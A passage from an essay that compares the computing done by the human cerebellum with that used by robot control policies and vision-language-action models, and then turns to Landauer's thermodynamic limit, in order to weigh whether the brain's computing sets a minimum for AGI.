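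Researchers have studied this learning with eyeblinks. If a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a tone, an animal learns to blink at the tone. Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* describes a 2007 experiment on ferrets whose cerebellum was no longer connected to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Swedish researchers stimulated the mossy fibres, as a tone would, and then the climbing fibres, as a puff of air would. The Purkinje cells learned to pause when the mossy fibres alone were stimulated, and in a living animal that pause produces the blink. Purkinje cells also learn when to pause, and they pause later if the puff comes later.

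Constantin concludes that a Purkinje cell stores the interval internally, and that simulating a brain may therefore take far more computing than running a model built only from connection strengths. But the timing could also come from the granule cells. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a computer model in which different granule cells fire at different moments after a signal arrives, so the set of active cells can indicate how much time has passed. A Purkinje cell could then learn an interval by adjusting its synapses with the granule cells that are active at the right moment.

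Even if Constantin is right, there are too few Purkinje cells to add much to the brain's total computation. People have at most about 28 million of them. Allowing a million FLOP/s for the computation inside each cell would add 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 3% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain. The total would rise substantially only if the far more numerous neurons of the cerebral cortex learned in the same way.

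### Making up for slow nerves

Conscious perception takes hundreds of milliseconds, which Constantin points out is too slow to guide a fast movement. If someone reaches quickly for a cup and their hand goes too far, it will have moved further by the time they see the error, so a correction based on the position they saw will be wrong.

Many researchers think the cerebellum solves this problem with a forward model, which predicts the sensory feedback from a movement before it arrives. When the motor cortex sends a command to the muscles, the cerebellum receives a copy and combines it with information about the body's current state to make the prediction. The brain can use this prediction to correct the movement immediately. When the actual feedback arrives, the cerebellum can learn from any difference between it and the prediction.

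This would explain a common symptom of damage to the cerebellum. When patients reach for something, their hand moves back and forth in large, slow swings. Constantin suggests that they overshoot the target, try to correct, and overshoot in the other direction.

### Counting neurons and counting synapses

Azevedo and colleagues published the standard neuron count in 2009. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, they found that the human brain has 86.1 billion neurons, 69.0 billion (80%) of them in the cerebellum.

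The total is uncertain, although it is given to a decimal place. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it rests on four brains, all from men, and that so small a sample puts the average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report a higher count for the cerebellum from an older method. They give 109 billion granule cells, against roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which still puts the cerebellum's share at a little over 80%.

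The cerebellum's large share of the brain's neurons doesn't mean it does a large share of the thinking. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2014) reports that the brain of an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% were in the cerebellum, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

Counting synapses gives a very different result. A neuron in the neocortex has about 7,000 synapses, according to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, while a granule cell receives only four or five inputs from mossy fibres. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on its few Purkinje cells. Estimates of their number range from 15 million (*Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*) to 28 million (Walløe and colleagues).

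Researchers also disagree about how many synapses each Purkinje cell has. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, put the average at about 360,000 dendritic spines and reject an older estimate of a million. Busch and Hansel estimate 400,000 to 600,000 spines. They think the number of inputs could still approach a million, because some human spines have several swellings that might each hold a synapse. The lowest and highest of these figures give the following totals:

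| Where the synapses are | Cells | Inputs per cell | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 69 billion | 4 to 5 | 0.28 to 0.35 trillion |
| Purkinje cells | 15 to 28 million | 360,000 to 1 million | 5.4 to 28 trillion |
| Cerebellum, both kinds of cell | | | 5.7 to 28 trillion |
| Neocortex | about 20 billion | about 7,000 | about 150 trillion |

On these figures, the cerebellum has between 4% and 16% of the synapses in the two structures combined. The calculation leaves out the cerebellum's less common neurons, and counting them would raise its share somewhat. Including the rest of the brain would lower it, since AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates 180 to 320 trillion synapses in total.

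The number of synaptic events also depends on how often the cells fire. If synapses in the cerebellum and the neocortex receive spikes equally often, removing the cerebellum reduces the count by the same 4% to 16%. Measured rates differ, however. Yamaura and colleagues list three measurements for resting granule cells in rodents, two between 0.1 and 0.15 spikes a second and one of 1.9. In their own model, mossy fibres fire eight times a second at rest.

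The cerebellum has roughly 4 × 10¹² synaptic events a second, assuming the lower granule-cell firing rates and 28 million Purkinje cells with 360,000 inputs each. The neocortex has 2.4 × 10¹³ at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, so the cerebellum accounts for about a seventh of the combined total. With the highest firing rate and synapse count, its share rises to about 70%, and leaving it out would cut the total by a factor of three.

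The cerebellum would also account for more of the brain's computation if most of that computation went to updating neurons rather than processing synaptic events. A model that used the same amount of computation for every neuron would use 80% of the total on the cerebellum, so leaving the cerebellum out would cut the total fivefold. Treating every neuron equally would probably be wasteful, since a cell with four or five inputs needs little computation. But even a fivefold cut is small compared with Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, which spans a factor of 10,000.

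The cerebellum's share of the brain's computing therefore doesn't match its share of the neurons, so at least that part of the argument for a floor's second premise fails. This also weakens the challenge from robots, because even if a machine could do all of the cerebellum's work with almost no computing, subtracting the cerebellum would barely lower most estimates of the brain's computing.

### Simulating a cerebellum

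Yamaura and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with as many neurons as a person's on the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. Their model had 68.6 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and used all 82,944 of the machine's processors. Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds.

The K computer could do at most 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Running the same program in real time would have taken 578 such machines, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is more than 6,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire brain, so someone could take it as evidence that his estimate is far too low.

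The simulation is better evidence of how much computing this way of simulating neurons takes. The program updated every neuron 10,000 times for each second of activity, although a granule cell in the model fired only about twice a second at rest. In a test on part of the machine, simulating a second took 416 seconds when the network received strong input and 403 seconds when it was at rest. If the running time had depended mainly on the number of spikes, the network would have run much faster at rest. The program also used 0.8 petabytes of memory, or about 150 bytes for each synapse.

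Despite all that computing, the model did less than a real cerebellum. Yamaura and colleagues tested it on a reflex that turns the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its Purkinje cells changed their firing rates by about as much as those of animals do. But its synapses could not change strength, so it could not learn. Its Purkinje cells also had too few synapses. The model had about 85 million Purkinje cells, and even if all its synapses had been on them, each cell would have had an average of only 63,000, about a sixth of Masoli and colleagues' estimate.

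Two of the same researchers, Yamazaki and Igarashi, had earlier built a much smaller model of the cerebellum that could learn, according to R&D World's *GPU-based Brain Research Helps Japanese Robot Swing for the Fences* (2013). It had 100,000 neurons and ran on a single graphics chip. On an ordinary processor, the model took 98 seconds to respond to a signal lasting one second. The graphics chip was about 100 times faster, which was enough to control a robot in real time. The robot learned when to swing a racket at a ball thrown by a toy pitching machine, and it learned the new timing when the researchers changed the ball's speed.

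The robot's model had about one neuron for every 700,000 in a human cerebellum. It learned to time a single movement, which shows that the circuit can do something useful at a tiny fraction of its natural size, but not how many neurons a whole repertoire of skills would take. Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, later ran a model of more than a million neurons in real time on four graphics chips, which let them simulate five days of learning in the eye-movement reflex.

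### Living without a cerebellum

Damage to the cerebellum makes people clumsy but does not paralyse them. Constantin describes patients who stagger, misjudge distances and cannot hold their eyes steady. They can still make each part of a movement, but they can no longer join the parts smoothly. In 1939 the neurologist Gordon Holmes quoted a patient with damage on one side who said he moved his good arm without thinking but had to think out each movement of the other.

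Other structures, including the motor cortex and the basal ganglia, can produce movement without the cerebellum, though not smoothly. A walking robot's computer also does the work of these structures, so comparing the computer with the cerebellum alone leaves out part of what it replaces.

A few people have grown up with no cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a woman who lived for 24 years without knowing hers was missing. She first stood unaided at four, spoke intelligibly at six and walked at seven, according to the report as quoted in ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*. She remained unsteady and never ran or jumped.

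Constantin writes that many people with this condition have lived independently and held jobs, usually with mild to moderate intellectual disability. But the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein told Gizmodo, for *Doctors discover a woman with no cerebellum*, that every documented case involved a profound deficit, despite a widespread belief that some people have no symptoms. The adults doctors can study are also unlikely to be typical. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, a long-term study of one patient, notes that many people with the condition die early and that the data on survivors are few and inconsistent. Most patients keep small remnants of the cerebellum.

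These cases show that a person can learn to walk, talk and hold a job with a fifth of the usual neurons. But the patients have intellectual disabilities as well as trouble with movement, so the cerebellum may still contribute to intelligence. Someone who loses the cerebellum as an adult may also fare differently from someone whose brain developed without one. Yu and colleagues thought that other parts of the woman's motor system had adapted to the missing cerebellum from early in life.

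### Language and thought

Patients with damage to the cerebellum also have trouble with tasks that require little or no movement. Constantin describes difficulties with planning puzzles, spatial reasoning and switching attention between sights and sounds. The same patients did well on similar tasks without switching, and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain could switch normally. Some patients produced grammatical sentences that made little sense, such as "It's a big job, but it's not easy." Poor control of the mouth would not explain the wrong conjunction.

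The cerebellum's connections also suggest a wider role. Constantin reports that nearly every region of the cerebral cortex, apart from the areas for sight and hearing, has a matching region in the cerebellum. Language is usually on the left side of the cerebral cortex, and its matching region is on the right side of the cerebellum. According to Walløe and colleagues, the anterior lobe is the part of the cerebellum most concerned with posture and walking, and it is only one of several lobes.

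Recent work also supports this, though less directly than the studies of patients. Masoli and colleagues' 2025 review lists language, higher cognition, emotion and social behaviour among the cerebellum's functions. Busch and Hansel found that Purkinje cells with several main branches are more common towards the back and sides of the human cerebellum, and suggest that the extra branches help with learning that combines many kinds of information. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because the shape of a cell does not show which tasks it performs.

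A robot as coordinated as a person would therefore do only part of what the cerebellum does. AGI would also need to do the rest, or at least the parts that affect reasoning and language, but it might not need a separate system for them.

### A workaround, or part of a loop

Byrnes speculates that the cerebellum exists only to make up for the slowness of other parts of the brain, especially the cerebral cortex. It learns which signal the cortex will send in a given situation, then sends that signal early when the situation recurs. This extends the forward model from movement to thought. The cortex has many outputs to predict, and more information about the situation makes each prediction more accurate, which would explain why the cerebellum has so many cells. If Byrnes is right, AGI could leave this system out, unless its main program were also too slow for the task.

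Cannell thinks the cerebellum shouldn't be considered on its own. Its modules have few connections with one another, but each has strong connections with a particular region of the cerebral cortex, and through it with the basal ganglia. He regards the loops these connections form as the brain's real working units, and doubts that the cerebellum does anything by itself, even in controlling movement. The ferret experiment is evidence that it can, since Purkinje cells learned to pause without any help from the cerebrum. But that experiment involved a reflex, which is much simpler than planning or speech, so the result may not apply to them.

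Cannell has also come to favour the idea that the cerebellum helps to train the cortex by working out which earlier signals contributed to a later result. As support, he notes that the earliest visual area has no matching region in the cerebellum. That area receives its input from the eye, so there is no earlier stage in the cortex to train. Constantin instead suggests that the region is missing because the cerebellum specialises in senses that an animal directs actively, such as touch, rather than in sight and hearing.

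Cannell considers the number of neurons a misleading measure of the cerebellum's share of the brain's computing. He says that granule cells have three or four synapses each and contribute less than a trillion in all. That is right for the inputs they receive from mossy fibres, but it leaves out the 5 to 28 trillion synapses they form onto Purkinje cells. Even counting those, the cerebellum has far fewer synapses than the neocortex. If the cerebellum does help to train the cortex, AGI would need another way to assign credit for results, and gradient descent already provides one for artificial networks.

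## How much computing robots need to move well

Leaving out the cerebellum barely lowers an estimate of the whole brain's computing, but robots could also be evidence about brains in general. If a few chips can do what billions of neurons do, nervous tissue may be a wasteful way to compute. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five steps:

1. Robots now move as fluidly as people do.
2. A few processors on board the robot supply all the computing this takes.
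3. Those processors do the job that the cerebellum does in a person.
4. The brain therefore uses far more computation on movement than movement requires.
5. Evolution built the rest of the brain from the same materials, so the rest is probably just as wasteful, and AGI will need far less computing than a brain does.

A robot that moves less well than a person would count against the argument only if the cause were too little computing power. The robot might instead have weak motors, or nobody may have found a good program for it.

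### How a program controls a legged robot

A two-legged robot falls over unless its motors correct its balance many times a second. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, name two main ways to compute the corrections.

In model-predictive control, the robot's computer uses equations that describe the body, including the weight and length of each limb. It measures the body's current state and calculates which sequence of forces over the next moments would best keep the robot upright and on course. It applies only the first of those forces, then measures again and repeats the calculation, so most of the computing happens while the robot moves.

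The other method does most of the computing in advance. Engineers simulate thousands of copies of the robot and let a small neural network control them, at first with random movements. A training program rewards the network for following commands, such as a target speed, and penalises it for falling or wasting energy. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make successful movements more likely. A simulation never matches a real robot exactly, so the engineers vary the friction, body mass and motor strength between copies. The finished network, called a control policy, turns sensor readings into motor commands.

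A policy usually leaves the fastest corrections to something simpler. In *Chasing Autonomy*, a 2026 study of humanoid running, *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that chooses a target angle for each joint 50 times a second, while separate controllers run at a higher rate and move the joints towards those targets. Atwi and colleagues give the rule that such a controller follows:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

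The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a shock absorber were slowing it down. Each correction takes a few operations.

The computing that the policy itself needs is also easy to estimate. A neural network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight:

FLOP/s = 2 × weights × updates per second

A policy with a million weights that updates 50 times a second therefore needs 2 × 10⁶ × 50 = 10⁸ FLOP/s.

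Real policies need close to this much computing. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.8-metre humanoid trained to run 100 metres in 14 seconds. Its policy has 471,970 weights and updates 50 times a second, so the formula gives 4.7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. The formula assumes that the network uses each weight once per update, but this policy applies about a third of its weights to each of the last ten sets of sensor readings. If it reprocesses all ten sets at every update, it needs about 1.9 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

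*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes an even smaller policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The reported layer sizes imply about 190,000 weights if the robot has around 50 sensor readings. The policy ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer board, and the robot moved better when the policy updated 100 times a second than at the 50 it was trained for.

Atwi and colleagues built their controller from 512 simulated neurons that communicate in spikes through about 45,000 connections. They modelled it on a culture of neurons that biologists could grow in a dish. With the best of the biologically plausible learning rules they tried, the network kept a simulated humanoid upright in every trial. The real robot walked for three to nine seconds under the network's control and fell every time.

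| Controller | Weights | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (*Isaac Sim-to-Real*) | about 190,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁷ | Walked and recovered from kicks |
| Sprinting humanoid (Huang and colleagues) | 471,970 | 50 | 5 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10⁸ | Ran 100 metres in 14 seconds |
| Spiking network (Atwi and colleagues) | about 45,000 | 500 | about 4 × 10⁷ | Walked in simulation, fell on the real robot |

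A single V100 performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is enough arithmetic for 500,000 copies of the sprinting policy. The cerebellum has roughly 4 × 10¹² synaptic events per second. If each event counts as one FLOP, the cerebellum does about 20,000 times as many operations per second as the policy. Step 2 of the argument is right for walking and running.

### Robots that also see and plan

None of these policies uses a camera. Huang and colleagues' robot senses only its own body, and they note that it would need other sensors to climb stairs or cross rough ground. A robot that has to find a cup and pick it up needs a much larger network. Many such robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements.

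Suppose a model with 5 billion weights processes an image of its surroundings ten times a second. Models of this kind usually cut an image into patches and apply most of their weights to every patch. With 300 patches, the total is 2 × 5 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10 = 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is 150,000 times as much as the sprinting policy needs, several times the estimate for the cerebellum, and near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the entire brain.

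Counting the chips inside a robot may miss most of the computing behind what it does, because some of that computing may happen elsewhere. The Next Web divides robot control into three loops: reflexes, which have to respond within 1 to 10 milliseconds; perception, within 30 to 100 milliseconds; and planning, within 1 to 10 seconds. Sending a signal over a long-distance network takes 30 to 300 milliseconds, and the delay varies unpredictably. Reflexes therefore have to run on the robot, but a data centre can do the planning.

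### The computing spent on training

The onboard figures also leave out the computing used to train the policy. Huang and colleagues trained theirs for about 15 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, with 32,768 simulated robots practising at once. At each card's full speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to run the policy for about 6,000 years.

If each synaptic event counts as one FLOP, the cerebellum would take about 100 days to process that many. Infants usually begin to walk at around a year old. Once training is included, the robot no longer seems to need thousands of times less computing than the brain.

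The training figure is an upper limit, since graphics cards rarely reach full speed and much of the computing went into simulating the robots' bodies and the ground, which a child doesn't have to do. But the calculation does show that comparing a finished policy with a cerebellum is unfair, because the cerebellum keeps learning throughout life. Huang and colleagues' policy went from simulation to the real robot with no further training. If the robot's legs wore down or its load changed beyond what the simulation had covered, engineers would have to retrain the policy.

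The comparison is fair if the question is only how much computing a skilled runner needs while running. The equivalent for AGI is the computing needed to operate a trained system. The comparison gives no reason to expect that training the system will take equally little computing.

### Running and balance

Step 1 holds for some kinds of movement and fails for others. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared legged robots with animals in *Why animals can outrun robots* and judged animals to be ahead on range, agility and robustness. Animals of every size were faster than similarly sized robots, and the gap widened on rough or soft ground. Robots lost much of their ability when they carried heavy loads or damaged a leg, while many lizards and insects can shed a limb and keep running.

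Robots have since overtaken people at sprinting in a straight line. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Robot Sets New 100m Record, Beats Usain Bolt's Time* (2026). It then hit a padded barrier and was visibly damaged. *SPRINT* (2026) reports that a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, has reached 5.9 metres a second.

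Sports scientists quoted in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) said that Tiangong Ultra did not run like a person. Huang and colleagues similarly criticize fast robots in general for flailing their arms while keeping their bodies rigidly upright. They trained their own robot on recordings of human movement to give it a more natural stride, and it learned to lean into corners by itself. In simulation, it recovered from every push at 5.5 metres a second, but at 6.5 metres a second it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

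More computing would probably not have made the robot run faster. At top speed, its hip and knee motors were working at about 99% of their maximum torque, and the simulated robot ran faster when the researchers raised that limit.

Burden and colleagues looked for the cause of the wider gap by comparing the parts of animals and robots. Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries, and a person has roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, while most robots have a handful of sensors. But carbon fibre is stiffer and stronger than bone for its weight, electric motors deliver at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle, and signals travel through cables at least a thousand times faster than through nerves.

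They concluded that most of the gap comes from how the parts work together. They imagined a cyborg with the best biological and engineered parts, including an enormous spiking neural network, and suspected that engineers still couldn't make it run as well as an animal. They thought even a simulated runner with perfect knowledge of its own body and almost unlimited computing would be less agile and robust than a real animal.

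If they are right, robots fall short of animals because engineers lack good designs and programs, not because the robots lack computing power. That would help the robot argument, because movement could still need little computation. But nobody has done the experiment, and Burden and colleagues also list the brain's far larger number of neurons and synapses as a possible advantage for animals. They leave open whether bigger brains are better for running.

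### Hands and unfamiliar places

Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists interviewed after an earlier race in Beijing were unimpressed. They consider sprinting the easy part of building a useful robot. Handling objects, especially unfamiliar ones, is harder.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews what robots could do by February 2026. Robots already delivered food in several cities and picked goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but in these cases engineers can arrange the setting around the robot or the job is fairly simple. Elsewhere robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence could turn a key in a lock, but it took about five times as long as a person, and it succeeded on average around 52% of the time across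 a set of similar challenges. No robot had come close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture.

Most demonstrations also took place in the setting where the robot had trained. Rivière and Denain found two household tasks, folding laundry and tidying, that robots had managed in new homes and with new objects. They consider the difficulty of adapting to new settings and objects the main obstacle to useful robots, ahead of slowness.

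Experts disagree about whether the obstacle is fundamental. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous despite the huge sums investors are spending to train them, and notes that researchers have been trying to get robots to handle objects for over 65 years. Physical Intelligence's robots have completed several dexterity challenges, including turning a key and spreading peanut butter, using cameras alone, after people demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. The challenges' designer says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had wrongly expected these tasks to require a sense of force.

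Progress since then has been fast. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, in November 2026. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and found its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier system's, depending on the kind of task. A humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the right order with 96% success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it included. The robot used two models, one to track the job and one to move its arms and hands.

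General-purpose language models have improved even faster at controlling robots. The robotics company XDOF tests them on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, 30 times each. Within two months, the success rate of OpenAI's best model rose from 19.6% to 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

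Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best model in 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal when the robot had no objects to move. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine.

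In all these results, robots have come closest to people when the movement is repetitive and the surroundings are predictable, and they are furthest behind when they have to handle soft or unfamiliar objects.

The successes with hands also took a lot of computing. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot controllers across many tests, and its top two are now general-purpose language models, ahead of every system designed for robots. In one test with real robots, the best model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model output. Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best model will finish nine in ten within a year, at about $12 each. Even then, it would need far more computing than a policy with half a million weights.

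A robot can also use a small policy to stay on its feet and a large model to plan what it does. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. It reports that they cannot control a humanoid without such a controller. Most of the computing goes to planning, which people do largely with the cerebral cortex.

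So steps 1 and 2 are each true of some robots, but not of the same ones. Robots that need only a few operations can walk and run, but those that come closest to using their hands as people do in unfamiliar places need far more.

### Why a brain might need more neurons than a robot

Step 3 is the weakest part of the comparison because the cerebellum shares control of movement with other parts of the brain and also contributes to language and thought. It helps control every skill a person has, while the sprinting policy only stands, turns, walks and runs.

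The number of skills may not explain the whole difference, however. A thousand separate policies of that size would have about 5 × 10⁸ weights in total, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the cerebellum's 5.7 trillion or more synapses, and a robot would need to run only the policy it was using. If human skills were separate programs like this one, the cerebellum would be far larger than it needs to be. Robot skills transfer poorly, whereas a person can use one skill to help with another or adjust it to a new object immediately, which suggests that human skills are not separate programs.

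The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed another explanation, that animals have to react in real time using slow parts. According to Burden and colleagues, a neuron takes on the order of a millisecond to respond, while artificial neurons can respond in less than a microsecond. If an animal has to react within a tenth of a second, its brain can therefore perform at most about 100 neural processing steps in sequence. The brain has to make up for this by doing many things at once.

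Doing things at once can take far more operations in total than doing them one after another. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million can find it in about 20 steps by checking one name at a time, because each check rules out half of the remaining names. Someone with time for only one step needs a million helpers, each checking a different name at the same moment, so the search takes a million operations instead of 20.

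Branwen contrasts most animals with *Portia*, a jumping spider that slowly plans complicated routes to its prey with a tiny brain. He suggests that engineers can turn every movement problem into one that, like *Portia*'s, allows slow planning. They can pause a simulation while a small network with many layers runs for as long as it needs, and resume it once the network has chosen an action. Once that network has mastered the task, they can train a faster one to imitate it. Imitation is much easier than learning by trial and error, and a network that reacts too late in training can keep learning, whereas an animal might die. Atwi and colleagues used the imitation step, training their spiking network to copy a policy that had already learned to walk.

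Branwen argues that the cerebellum is large more because neurons are slow than because movement is difficult, so a machine with fast parts doesn't need anything as large. As evidence, he points out that the largest robotics models usually had fewer than 10 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models. His argument is the best support for step 4.

Two readers gave reasons to doubt this evidence. One replied that companies may have invested less in robotics than in other kinds of AI. The other pointed out that a network with few weights can still do a lot of computation. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a network that deals with images or movement can reuse the same weights, as the vision-language-action model does with its 300 patches. A brain cannot easily use one synapse in many places, so it needs many copies. If this is right, robots need much less memory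 than brains, but not necessarily many fewer operations.

Insects are a problem for Branwen's explanation too. Burden and colleagues mention parasitic wasps that fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Like humans, wasps have slow neurons and have to react in time. Small animals generally have less time to react than large ones, because they hit the ground sooner when they stumble, although signals also have less distance to travel in a small body. Still, the need to react quickly doesn't by itself require a large brain, so the human cerebellum, with 69 billion neurons, is probably doing something that the wasp's nervous system isn't.

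The wasp also weakens the claim that neurons are wasteful. Evolution, like engineers, can produce a very efficient controller when the job is narrow. Robots and wasps both have a limited set of abilities, which may explain their small controllers better than any difference between chips and neurons.

### The part of control that bodies do

A body's mechanics can make it easier to control. Nihat Ay and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute worked out mathematically how complex a controller has to be when it can rely on those mechanics. Legs can bend only in certain ways, and gravity and friction rule out most of the movements that would otherwise be possible, so the controller needs to deal only with the situations that remain.

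They tested the theory on a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk with a tripod gait, in which the middle leg on one side moves together with the front and back legs on the other. A network with the equivalent of 65 neurons was enough to control it. They estimated that a conventional controller designed without regard to the robot's mechanics would have needed vastly more.

Real robots use the same principle. The spring-like rule at each joint absorbs small bumps without help from the policy. Ranger, a walking robot that Burden and colleagues describe, covered 65 kilometres on one battery charge, using half as much energy relative to its weight as a person. Its design relied on a smooth track, though, and a small stone could have tripped it. When a body handles more of the movement by relying on predictable surroundings, its controller can have fewer ways to respond if those surroundings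 change.

This helps explain why walking takes so little computation, but it also means that the low requirement may be specific to walking. The 65-neuron controller works because physics has already ruled out most of the possibilities. There is no obvious equivalent for proving a theorem or understanding a contract, since the body does nothing to narrow down which next steps in a proof are worth trying.

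### From movement to general intelligence

Step 5 rests on the assumption that whatever makes the brain inefficient at running makes it about equally inefficient at everything else. Branwen's explanation gives this some support. The cerebral cortex also uses slow neurons, and the same cells have to serve both for escaping a predator and for unhurried thought. If the need to react quickly led brains to evolve wide, resource-intensive circuits, people may have to use those circuits even for tasks that have no deadline. A machine could do such tasks with a smaller network that takes more steps.

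Branwen extends his argument to thought. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as walking, have often been harder to give to machines than skills people find difficult, such as mathematics. He infers that abstract reasoning is not intrinsically hard. He thinks it takes huge networks at first only because people struggle to write down examples of it, and that very small models may eventually reason better than people while knowing few facts.

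That is a prediction about reasoning, so the evidence for it has to come from programs that reason, not from robots. The robots' small policies cover only a narrow part of what people do with their bodies. The policies can be small partly because physical laws never change and the body's mechanics help control movement, and most intellectual tasks lack such features. Tasks that require factual knowledge are especially different. A network can apply one rule about balance at every moment, but it has to store each fact, such as the date of a treaty, separately because it can't work it out from the rules of physics.

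The factor of 20,000 between the sprinting policy and the cerebellum therefore can't be applied to the rest of the brain. Dividing Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 20,000 would give 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for AGI, but this would assume that running is representative of everything people can do and that the whole cerebellum is used only for running.

Robots can match or beat people at a bodily skill with far fewer operations than a count of synaptic events in the nervous tissue would suggest, at least while using the skill. This refutes one claim in the argument that the brain's computing is a minimum for AGI. Anyone who still holds that view has to explain why thinking should be different from running. There are plausible explanations, but they depend on facts we can't infer from the number of neurons in the brain, such as how much knowledge thinking draws on and how far a better method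 could shorten it.

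## Whether the brain is close to the physical limits of computing

The argument for a floor also relies on the claim that the brain is close to the most energy-efficient computer physics allows. Whether this is true depends on which physical limit is used. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses hundreds of thousands of times more energy per operation than thermodynamics requires. It may be much closer to the limit for ordinary wires and switches, though the main argument for this has serious weaknesses.

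### The least heat a computer can release

To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before. Beforehand the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings, taken together, to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain what the cell loses, and they do so by absorbing heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

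heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits could erase

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

This is seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even at 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the top of his range, the brain would have to erase about seven million bits per event. A synapse's strength stores at most about five bits, so it is hard to see what those bits could be.

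The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's limit in this way is like using the population of the world to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found the limit useful for answering the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes.

Much of the brain's energy goes on things other than erasing bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, says that a neuron runs complicated machinery just to move one bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel similarly says that some biological systems use chemical gradients involving billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. He accepts that biology can be very energy-efficient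 in certain cases, but thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is nearly optimal

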